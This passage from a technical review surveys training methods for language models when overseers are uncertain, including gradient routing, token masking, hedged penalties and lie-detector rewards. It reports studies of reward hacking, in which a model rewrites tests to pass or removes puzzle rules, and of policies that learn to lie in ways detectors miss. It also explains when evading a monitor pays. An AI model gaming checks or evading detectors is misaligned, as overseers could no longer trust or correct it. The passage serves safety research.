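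These choices make it hard to compare weighted and unweighted training fairly. DPO has a setting, $\beta$, that multiplies the score gap. In the tests with PaLM 2-L's labels, the scaled version of DPO worked best with $\beta$ at 0.3, while ordinary DPO worked best at 0.1. The larger value partly made up for the smaller updates. If a developer adds weights without changing the other settings, any change in the results may come partly from the smaller updates.

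## Partial updates: limiting what an uncertain case may change

Down-weighting multiplies a case's whole gradient (all the changes it would make to the policy's parameters) by one number. A partial update keeps some of those changes and blocks the rest, by limiting which parameters can change, which passage the policy learns from, or the direction in which it learns. Most experiments on these methods used missing or wrong labels rather than verdicts an overseer had marked as uncertain, so they are indirect evidence about uncertain cases.

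### A part of the network that can be deleted

In *gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, the developer steers what a network learns from labelled examples of something unwanted into a chosen part of the network, then deletes that part. A later version, *selective gradient masking*, comes from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It sets aside a few attention heads and neurons before training and treats text according to its label:

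| Label | Set-aside part | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly the unwanted subject | Learns | Active, but doesn't learn |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Learns | Learns |
| Clearly something else | Switched off | Learns |

After training, the developer sets the set-aside parameters to zero.

The method limits what clear cases may change but lets an uncertain case change any part of the network. It relies on what Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Suppose a developer wants a model that doesn't know Spanish, and training on labelled Spanish text has already taught the set-aside part some of the language. When the model trains on an unlabelled Spanish sentence, that part is active and raises the probability of the correct next word from 0.1 to 0.8. The push on that word's raw score equals one minus its probability, so the push falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The rest of the network therefore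 learns little from the sentence, and deleting the set-aside part later removes most of the Spanish.

Some direct evidence supports this. Cloud and colleagues steered only the token for "California" into one dimension of a model with 303 million parameters, and afterwards the tokens for Oregon and Sacramento were closely aligned with that dimension too. They also tried a rival method in which the separate parts never process the same text together, so absorption can't happen. It removed the unwanted subject only when every example had a label.

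Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly unlabelled text changed each part of their network. Spanish text changed the set-aside part much more than English text did. But the rest of the network changed by similar amounts for both languages, so the results support the theory less strongly than expected. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of the changes may matter as well as their size.

### Routing compared with filtering

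Filtering, the obvious alternative, drops every example with an unwanted label. It works well if the labels are complete, but any unwanted example without a label trains the whole network. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories about trees and forests. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering did. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

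Shilov and colleagues measured the leak by training a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, leaving 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition. The leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest model they tested was tiny by current standards.

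They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, and used the site's own topic classifier to label the articles. The labels had natural gaps because biology also appears in articles about medicine or the environment. The table shows the share of an unfiltered model's training compute needed to match each model.

| Subject | Masking | Filtering out biology | Filtering out biology and related subjects |
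|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| General knowledge | 95% | 110% | 115% |

Masking removed the most knowledge of biology and did far less damage to related subjects than the broad filter. On general knowledge, the masked model performed like one trained with about 5% less compute, while filtering left room for more general text.

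In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the approach to larger models, with up to 5 billion parameters. They found that deleting a part still worked about as well as filtering with complete labels. With partial labels, they report that deletion removed unwanted capabilities far better than filtering did.

None of these experiments tests the middle row of the first table as a treatment for uncertain verdicts. In the bilingual experiments, Spanish stories lost their labels at random. In the Wikipedia experiment, each article got its highest-scoring topic, however low the score. A developer could also send uncertain cases to the set-aside part alone, which amounts to lowering the cutoff. But removing that part might then also remove any useful skills learned from false positives.

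### Routing in reinforcement learning

Cloud and colleagues also tried routing on a very small policy that moves around a five-by-five grid. The policy should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the overseer sees which one it reached only in some episodes, and the policy can detect when it is being observed. Trained with an ordinary penalty, the policy learned to avoid the ghost when observed but go to nearby ghosts when unobserved. With routing, overseeing 5% of squares worked as well as overseeing 30% did with the other methods.

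Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, brought the idea to language models. Their method, GRAFT, deals with cheating that earns reward and that the overseer detects only some of the time:

1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete.
2. The policy writes answers with both sets active. The overseer flags some answers but never changes their reward.
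3. Unflagged answers update both sets. Flagged answers update only the set to be deleted, at double strength. Without the doubling, the policy would learn flagged behaviour more slowly, and the flag would act as a mild penalty.
4. Some updates train the set to be kept on its own, usually on tasks where cheating is impossible, so that it works without the other.
5. The developer deletes the second set before release.

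Since a flag never lowers the reward, the policy gains nothing by hiding from the overseer.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the test that checked its solution. It could cheat by making the test always pass, by removing the rule that each number is used once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The overseer detected every cheat of the first kind and none of the others. With a reward penalty, the policy stopped making the test always pass but removed the rule in about 26% of answers. A developer who relied on the overseer would have thought the policy was honest. With GRAFT, the policy cheated in 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before training, and solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles. When both sets learned from every answer, deleting one still left cheating at about 22%, so the low cheating rate depended on the routing.

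Absorption probably doesn't explain this result. During training, the policy made the test always pass in up to 38% of answers. This already earned the full reward, so the policy had little to gain from discovering other cheats. Deleting the second set of neurons then removed this behavior. In some of the paper's six smaller environments, policies did use undetected cheats throughout training, but GRAFT reduced those too. Ward and colleagues don't know exactly why, and in their exploratory tests the gradients didn't separate as clearly as Shilov and colleagues found.

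In the smaller environments, they also made the overseer miss more cheats, until it flagged only 10% of those it could recognise. GRAFT still led to less cheating than a penalty at every level, but the policy often did the intended task less well. GRAFT also failed outright in some cases. In an addition task where the policy earned extra reward for filler words, swapping which words the overseer could detect left cheating at about 60%. In a sorting task, the policy cheated so consistently that it never produced the honest answers it needed to learn from.

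This is the closest routing has come to being tested with an unreliable overseer, but the overseers were simple rules with blind spots. They made confident mistakes and gave no intermediate scores. Ward and colleagues also chose environments where penalties were known to backfire, so the results don't show how often routing would be the better choice.

### Masking or penalising a passage

An overseer may doubt one sentence in an otherwise good reply. Standard GRPO would spread a penalty for that sentence over the whole answer. The developer can instead give each token $t$ its own advantage $A_t$ and a mask $m_t$ of 0 or 1, and update the policy $\pi$ along

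$$\sum_t m_t A_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Suppose a 200-token answer has an advantage of +1, and the overseer doubts one sentence of 20 tokens. Setting $m_t$ to 0 for that sentence lets the policy learn from the other 180 tokens. Setting $A_t$ to −1 there penalises the sentence and still rewards the rest. Masking isn't entirely neutral, though. If the sentence before the doubtful one leads into it, rewarding the first can make the second more likely.

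The best evidence for working at the level of individual tokens comes from pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models without harming their knowledge of biology. They either skipped the loss on medical tokens but left them as context, or skipped the loss and also replaced the tokens with a placeholder. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as dropping whole documents did, with less harm to biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the medical performance of a model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 to match one trained with whole documents dropped.

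Rathi and Radford dealt with an unreliable classifier by lowering its cutoff to filter more tokens, and found that this could still work well with enough pretraining compute. Lowering the cutoff treats doubtful tokens as medical, which makes sense when a developer can spare some harmless text but is much less attractive when each mask removes something useful for the model to learn.

Masking can also protect a model from wrong labels. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a small model learned to recognise names in text from labels that contained errors. Masking exactly the wrong labels brought its performance close to that of a model trained on clean labels. This requires knowing which labels are wrong, but masks based on estimates also narrowed the gap. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets*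 (2026) describes a similar approach that scores the tokens in each example and skips the noisy ones. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports better results from masking tokens than from masking documents, but its method chose tokens based on the model's own errors, not an overseer's doubts.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that gives each sentence of the reasoning its own reward if the final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets the same penalty, presumably including any sound steps. According to *BALTO* (2026), researchers have done little work on token-level rewards for reducing false statements. A safety version would skip or penalise only the sentence in a reply that a detector flags as suspect, but this appears to be untested.

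### Learning in one direction

Some overseers are reliable only when they reject an answer. For example, a program that fails a valid unit test has a bug, but a buggy program can still pass a few tests. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on answers from two Qwen3 models before training.

| Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong |
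|---|---|---|
| Public unit tests, three coding benchmarks | 100% | 20–67% |
| Format and constraint checks on logic puzzles | 100% | 73–78% |
| The model looking for errors in its own maths | 96–97% | 44–46% |

Their method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less probable and never directly reinforces accepted ones. If $c$ of the $G$ answers in a group pass, the push against each rejected answer is proportional to

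$$\frac{c}{G} \cdot 2\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the reference copy of the policy, $\sigma(z)$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ sets how quickly the push fades. Suppose 2 of 8 answers pass and $\beta$ is 1. A rejected answer that is as probable as under the reference copy gets a push of 0.25, and one that is 20 times less probable than under the reference copy gets a push of 0.024. If every answer fails, there is no update, because the group gives no evidence of which answers should become more probable instead.

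Xu and colleagues measured how often at least one of 16 answers was right. Averaged over five benchmarks, the smaller model scored 46.9% before training, 48.9% with GRPO and 52.9% with NOPO. The larger model scored 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. These are direct tests on unreliable verdicts, but the gains came mainly from code and logic puzzles. On the maths benchmark, where the overseer was a language model, NOPO was 0.9 points better than GRPO for the smaller model and 0.5 points worse for the larger. That overseer caught only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, so NOPO had little to learn from. The measure also favours methods that keep a policy's answers varied, and is less informative about how often a single answer is right.

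### Successes and failures teach different things

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied one-directional training with ordinary correctness rewards. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on only right answers, only wrong answers, or both.

Training only on right answers quickly made the policies' next-word predictions less varied and their answers shorter, while training only on wrong answers kept the output varied and made it longer. Training only on wrong answers also raised the training reward more slowly but gave better results on new problems. Neither was a good substitute for using both. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without working through the problem when it was trained only on right answers. Training it only on wrong answers made its reward fluctuate, and it eventually produced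 garbled text. A distilled DeepSeek model got worse under either treatment.

The garbled text makes sense given how GRPO's updates work. If 2 of 8 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so the advantages sum to zero. If the two right answers are left out of the update, the remaining terms only lower the probability of wrong answers, without steering the freed probability toward any particular answer.

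An earlier paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reported that training only on failures consistently made models more likely to find a right answer in several attempts. Tang and colleagues found that it did no better than match ordinary training on this measure, and only for Qwen2.5-7B-Math. NOPO's better results don't necessarily contradict this finding, because its push against failed answers fades and it skips groups in which every answer fails. Its accepted answers were also much less trustworthy, so it lost less by ignoring them.

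A developer can train in both directions, learning from successes and failures. In Tang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, giving successes half the weight of failures worked best on new problems. A developer can also learn from clear cases in both directions and restrict only the uncertain ones, as the Nemotron rule does by blocking positive advantages for cut-off answers.

Which updates to restrict depends on which verdicts are reliable. Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so it would be safer to ignore their doubtful rejections than their doubtful acceptances. But ignoring rejections can also discard useful training signal. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and near misses are probably among the failures an overseer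 finds hardest to judge.

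## Hedged penalties: scaling the penalty to the probability of a violation

Partial updates restrict what the policy learns from a reward, while a hedged penalty changes the reward itself.

### Three penalty shapes

Let $p$ be the overseer's probability that an output is a violation and $F$ the full penalty. The usual yes-or-no penalty is a *step*, which jumps from zero to $F$ at the cutoff $c$. A *line* makes the penalty proportional to $p$. A *ramp* keeps the penalty at zero until $p$ reaches a point $a$, then raises it to $F$ as $p$ increases.

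$$\text{step} = \begin{cases} F & p \geq c \\ 0 & p < c \end{cases} \qquad \text{line} = pF \qquad \text{ramp} = F \cdot \max\left(0, \frac{p-a}{1-a}\right)$$

The table shows what an output pays if $F$ is 1, $c$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.3.

| Probability of a violation | Step | Line | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

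With a step, the policy gains from a lower score only if the output crosses the cutoff. Lowering the score from 0.55 to 0.45 removes the whole penalty, but lowering it from 0.95 to 0.55 changes nothing. With a line, every 0.1 reduction in the score lowers the penalty by 0.1. This applies even to an output at 0.10, which is probably fine, so the policy has a small incentive to avoid any subject that raises the score. The ramp removes that incentive below 0.3 but increases the pressure to lower scores above 0.3, where each 0.1 reduction lowers the penalty by 0.14.

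A compliant output with a score of 0.55 receives a penalty of 1 under the step, 0.55 under the line and 0.36 under the ramp, and a real violation with the same score receives the same penalty. If the scores are calibrated, 100 such outputs include 45 compliant ones, which receive 45% of the total penalty under all three shapes. The line gives the same total penalty as a perfect overseer would, 55, while the step gives 100 and the ramp 36. This no longer holds if the overseer is overconfident, because most of its scores are near 0 or 1 and the line then works much like a step.

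Standard GRPO can also undo the hedge because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four answers to a prompt have violation probabilities of 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, and nothing else affects their rewards. Their linear penalties are nearly equal, but after the division their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Dr. GRPO avoids this because it skips the division. The problem is also smaller if another part of the reward, such as helpfulness, varies within the group.

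### When a violation still pays

A penalty deters a violation only if it outweighs what the policy gains from the violation. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied this with a lie detector and a step penalty. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted information the model had received earlier in the conversation. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

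If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie earns on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

This is more than 1 only if $t$ is below one third. At a detection rate of 80%, a lie earns −0.4, so telling the truth is better.

More generally, let $u$ be the reward for an undetected violation, $h$ for a compliant output and $d$ for a detected violation. A violation has a higher expected reward than compliance if the detection rate $t$ is below $(u-h)/(u-d)$. A harsher penalty lowers this threshold. If the reward for a detected lie were −8, a detection rate of 10% would be enough to remove the expected gain from lying.

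False positives raise the threshold if they receive the same penalty as true positives. If the detector flags a share $f$ of truthful answers and each flagged answer scores −1, truthful answers score $1 - 2f$ on average. Lying scores higher on average if $t$ is below $(1+2f)/3$, which is 40% when $f$ is 10%.

For a graded penalty with the same stakes, the full penalty is 3, the difference in reward between an undetected and a detected lie. Lying is advantageous if the lie's score is below 0.33 under the line, 0.50 under the step, and 0.53 under the ramp. The ramp penalizes wrongly suspected answers least, but here it also leaves lying advantageous over the widest range of scores.

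### Detection rates that produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Their detector was a small classifier that read the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They used the rewards above to simulate human preferences, which favored an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth 5% of the time. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then used GRPO to train a policy on its scores.

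Deterring the policies from lying required a detection rate far above one third. A policy trained with a 95% detection rate lied in 8% of its answers, while one trained with a 57% rate lied in 93%. The turning point was between 60% and 75%, depending on the experiment. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%.

The calculation fails because training changes the detection rate. The 57% refers to lies in the original dataset, but the trained policy's lies almost always evaded the detector. At a detection rate of zero, a lie earns a reward of 2 no matter how large the penalty for detected lies is.

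A detector's average detection rate can hide a kind of lie that earns more reward than the truth. Suppose a detector catches 86% of the most common lies but only 20% of a rarer kind that makes up a tenth of the total. It catches about 79% of lies overall. The common lies earn an average reward of −0.58, but the rarer kind earns 1.4, which is more than the truth earns, so training can make it common. Learnable errors like this can make training with a checker collapse.

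The detector's scores also show where the step penalty stopped working. Nearly all the answers from the policy trained at 57% scored below the cutoff and so avoided the penalty, but many scored well above truthful answers. A penalty that rose linearly with the score would still have applied to those answers. Cundy and Gleave didn't test one, and it might only have taught the policy to lower its scores further.

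### Detector accuracy, drift and exploration

A more accurate detector helps partly by leaving fewer undetected lies for the reward model to learn from. Cundy and Gleave also trained a better reward model, using the true reward values directly. It learned the detector's weaknesses more easily, so policies became honest only at detection rates above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. Larger models may also make honesty harder to train, although detectors that read their activations tend to be more accurate too.

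The strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference copy mattered much more at a detection rate of about 70% than at about 90%. At 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The reference copy seldom lied, so a policy that stayed close to it was mostly honest. A drift penalty wouldn't give this protection if the reference copy already committed the violation.

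GRPO scores new answers that the policy generates, and this exploration gave the policy more chances to find answers that the detector missed. DPO instead learns from a fixed set of pairs. Policies trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, and lying rose gradually as detection got worse. These rates are close to what would happen if the policy copied the labels. At 70% detection, the simulated preferences favour the lie in about 25% of pairs (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 73%).

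In the main experiments, a trusted reviewer checked each flagged answer, so truthful answers kept their reward. Cundy and Gleave also tried penalising flagged answers without review, which would save 48,600 expensive labels in a typical setup. Most policies were still honest at detection rates of 80% to 90%. Above 90%, lying increased again in these preliminary runs, possibly because penalties on truthful answers gave the reward model more information about the detector. Detectors set to catch more than 99% of lies also flagged over 10% of truthful answers.

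The exact turning point probably won't apply in other settings, because these results come from one dataset, simulated preferences and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The calculation is still useful for ruling out penalties. If a violation increases expected reward at the detection rate measured before training, the penalty is too weak even without evasion.

### Partial credit and uncertainty

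A reward of 0.5 can mean that an answer is half right or that it has a 50% chance of being right. Only the second is hedging, because an overseer that could judge the answer with certainty would give it 0 or 1, but would still give 0.5 to a half-right answer. Experiments on "graded" rewards often test scores for partly right answers rather than hedging.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) gives an example of hedging. A language-model judge compares the end of a response with a reference answer and outputs 1 or 0. The hard reward is that output. The soft reward is the probability of "1" if the judge outputs 1, and one minus the probability of "0" if it outputs 0. The two formulas give the same number if the probabilities of "1" and "0" add up to one.

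Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.6, so the soft reward is 0.6. If the judge samples its verdict, the hard reward is 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. Its average is also 0.6, so using the soft reward only removes the random variation. If the judge always outputs the more probable token, the hard reward is 1 every time, and using the soft reward lowers the average from 1 to 0.6.

### Graded and yes-or-no rewards compared

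Practitioners often recommend graded rewards because such rewards distinguish between answers that would all fail a yes-or-no test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide based on reinforcement learning runs, advises making rewards continuous wherever possible. The experiments mostly support this for partial credit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compared three rewards for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. The first reward required an exact match with the reference answer. The second gave partial credit for overlapping words, and the third also gave 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format. After at most 180 steps, the exact-match reward had the lowest accuracy in all three pairs of comparisons, averaging 27.1% against 30.5% and 30.7% for the other two. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

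The policy trained on exact matches did worse mainly because it left more answers unfinished. On questions that needed several linked facts, it failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with partial credit and 5.0% when credit for format was added. With longer training, the exact-match policy came last in only two of three runs, so part of its disadvantage may have been a slow start.

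In an earlier study that the same paper cites, which used models with at least 3 billion parameters, a yes-or-no reward for exact matches worked better than plain partial credit for overlapping words, because the policy trained with partial credit stopped giving final answers. Partial credit worked better only after the researchers added a penalty for missing answers. In a third study, partial credit worked better with a model of 7 billion parameters, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference.

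More varied rewards don't necessarily make a policy better. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. Before training, they counted how many groups of eight rewrites had rewards that differed within the group. After training, they measured how often the model's queries returned a useful document in the top three results.

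| Reward | Groups with different rewards | Useful document in top three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Yes or no | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results and expert criteria | 44–45% | 73.6–74.0% |

The graded search reward gave many more groups a learning signal, but the rewritten queries were no better than the originals. Accuracy improved when the researchers added a judge's scores on criteria from experts, although this hardly changed the number of groups with a learning signal. The results depended on what the score measured as well as how finely it was graded.

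For factual answers, a yes-or-no reward can be a deliberate choice. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that depends on whether a response contains any errors when checked against retrieved documents. A policy can't raise this reward by padding an answer with easy true claims, but long answers are less likely to earn it. If each of 20 claims has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole answer is free of errors only 36% of the time.

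### Probabilities as rewards for robots

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned probability of success directly as the reward. The reward model Robometer estimated this probability from camera images. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed the task rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points.

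This compares a learned score with the truth, so it doesn't show that a yes-or-no version of Robometer would have done better. It does show how a graded score can make a failure more common. At the start, wrong-drawer failures had an average reward of 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts together 0.32. Luo and colleagues show that, under weak training with a drift penalty, an outcome $c$ becomes more frequent if

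$$E[r \mid c] > E[r]$$

A hedged penalty discourages a violation only if it brings the response's reward below the average for that prompt. Suppose a violating response earns 0.9 for helpfulness, and the overseer estimates a 40% probability that it is a violation. Scaling a full penalty of 1 by that probability subtracts 0.4, which leaves a reward of 0.5. If the average answer to that prompt earns 0.35, training still makes the violation more common despite the penalty.

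A developer can check this before training by labelling a sample of the policy's outputs and comparing the average reward for violations with the average reward for the outputs they would replace. Luo and colleagues' version of the check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It can't predict violations that the policy never produces at the start, which is a serious limit when a policy can learn to evade its overseer.

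### Safe completions

OpenAI used a graded safety reward when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which multiplies a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A fully compliant reply has a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation has 0, and a borderline violation of low severity falls in between. Intermediate scores therefore mainly reflect severity, so they are closer to partial credit than to hedging. The formula would also work if $s$ were $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of a violation. The reward would then be $h - ph$, so the penalty would grow linearly with $p$ and equal the reply's full helpfulness score at $p = 1$.

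Some invented scores show what the product encourages:

| Reply to a question with safe and dangerous uses | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Most of the detail, slightly over the line | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

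The policy earns more for a useful overview than for a refusal. But it earns even more for a reply that slightly breaks the rules, so the developer must set the safety scores low enough that such a reply earns less than the overview. A violation also never earns less than a useless reply, which earns 0. If the overseer scored violations only as 0 or 1, a violation with a helpfulness of 0.9 would earn more on average than the safe overview whenever the detection rate was below 1 − 0.6/0.9, or one third.

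Yuan and colleagues compared this method with training a model to either comply or refuse, keeping the rest of the training the same. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when the prompt was plainly benign or malicious. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Its unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful, although it produced slightly more of them on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

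Human reviewers broadly agreed, rating 90% of the new model's replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower.

This is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the graded safety score, because the new model also learned from different example answers and earned reward for offering alternatives. A fairer test of grading would keep those changes but round each safety score to 0 or 1.

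### Discounts for suspected shortcuts

A developer can also reduce the reward of an answer that looks like cheating. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small models on programming problems where the models could earn full reward without solving the problem. To measure how much an answer looked like cheating, they used 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, each with one sentence about taking a shortcut and one about doing the task properly. They averaged the difference between the model's internal activations on the two sentences across the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction.

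Each answer gets a score for how far its activations point in that direction. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives $z_i$. Wu and Tang tried two penalties, both applied before GRPO computes the advantages:

$$r_i' = r_i - \alpha\max(z_i, 0) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_i' = r_i\,(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)) \ \text{ if } z_i > 0$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Answers with below-average suspicion receive no penalty. They also receive no bonus, because a bonus would encourage the policy to lower its suspicion score instead of solving the problem.

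The table gives results with $\alpha = 2$. Cheating rates come from tests where cheating was possible, and solution rates from tests where it wasn't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheated | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheated | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
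| Multiplied penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Cheating impossible in training, no penalty | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The reward amounts help explain why multiplying worked better. A program that passed the tests earned 3.5, and one that ran but failed them earned 0.5. For a successful shortcut with $z = 1$, subtraction leaves a reward of 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, while multiplication leaves −1.62. With the weaker discount at $\alpha = 1$, multiplication would leave 0.94, also more than an honest failure earns, and Phi-4-mini cheated 84.0% of the time at that setting.

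The multiplied penalty is also less graded than it looks. Since $\sigma(z)$ is at least 0.5 for any answer with an above-average suspicion score, $\alpha = 2$ removes the whole reward as soon as $z$ rises above zero, even if the answer is correct and honest. The penalty therefore jumps at the group's average and then keeps growing with $z$. Because suspicion is measured relative to the group, some answers will be above average even if no answer involves cheating, and some will escape the penalty even if they all do.

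The multiplied penalty still did little measured harm to honest work. When cheating was impossible, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the multiplied penalty and 15.2% without it. The subtracted penalty lowered this to 12.7%. If suspicion is mostly unrelated to correctness, the multiplied penalty acts like a checker that randomly rejects many right answers, which slows learning without changing its direction.

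These results cover one kind of shortcut. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against learnable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### Adjusting the penalty to observed violations

Each of these designs requires someone to choose the size of the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts the penalty according to how often violations occur. The method chooses actions for a deployed AI agent and doesn't train its policy.

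At each step, the agent has several possible actions, including a cautious default $a_0$ such as doing nothing. It gives each action $a$ a utility $U(a)$, and several overseers give it scores $q_i(a)$. The method picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|$$

The sum measures how far the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the default, not the probability of a violation. An action is also penalized when an overseer rates it better than the default. The setting $\lambda_t$ determines how much these differences matter.

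After each action, the method observes a loss $\ell_t$, which can be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For a target violation rate $\alpha$ and a step size $\eta$, it sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and an action without one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 such actions to cancel the effect of one violation, which is exactly a 5% rate. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps gives

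$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}$$

As long as $\lambda$ stays within a fixed range, the second term shrinks towards zero and the average loss approaches the target. This holds even if the overseers' scores are uncalibrated and the cases change over time. But the method requires a high enough $\lambda$ to reliably lead to safe actions, so it fails if the default is harmful.

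Overman and Bayati tested the method on software tasks, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent with harmful goals, and on text-based games, where it reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. In both settings, violation rates closely matched the targets.

The guarantee covers only observed violations. If half of violations go unnoticed, the method can hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%, because each missed violation lowers $\lambda$ as if the action had been safe. Using the same rule to set a training penalty would also introduce the problem from the lie-detector study, since a policy that learned to evade detection would reduce its own penalty.

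## Pessimistic rewards: scoring lower where the reward model is unsure

A pessimistic reward lowers an output's reward wherever the reward model's score is uncertain, even if that score is high, whereas a hedged penalty lowers the reward of an output that is probably a violation. The argument for pessimistic rewards is based on what happens when a policy searches for high scores.

### Why high scores are often overestimates

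Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as *best-of-n sampling*. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. The highest score usually reflects both good quality and an error that raised it.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works out the average overestimate when quality and error both follow normal distributions. Let $V$ be the variance of the errors, $q$ the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, and $m_N$ the average highest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The reward model then overestimates the winner by

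$$\sqrt{V(1-q)}\;m_N$$

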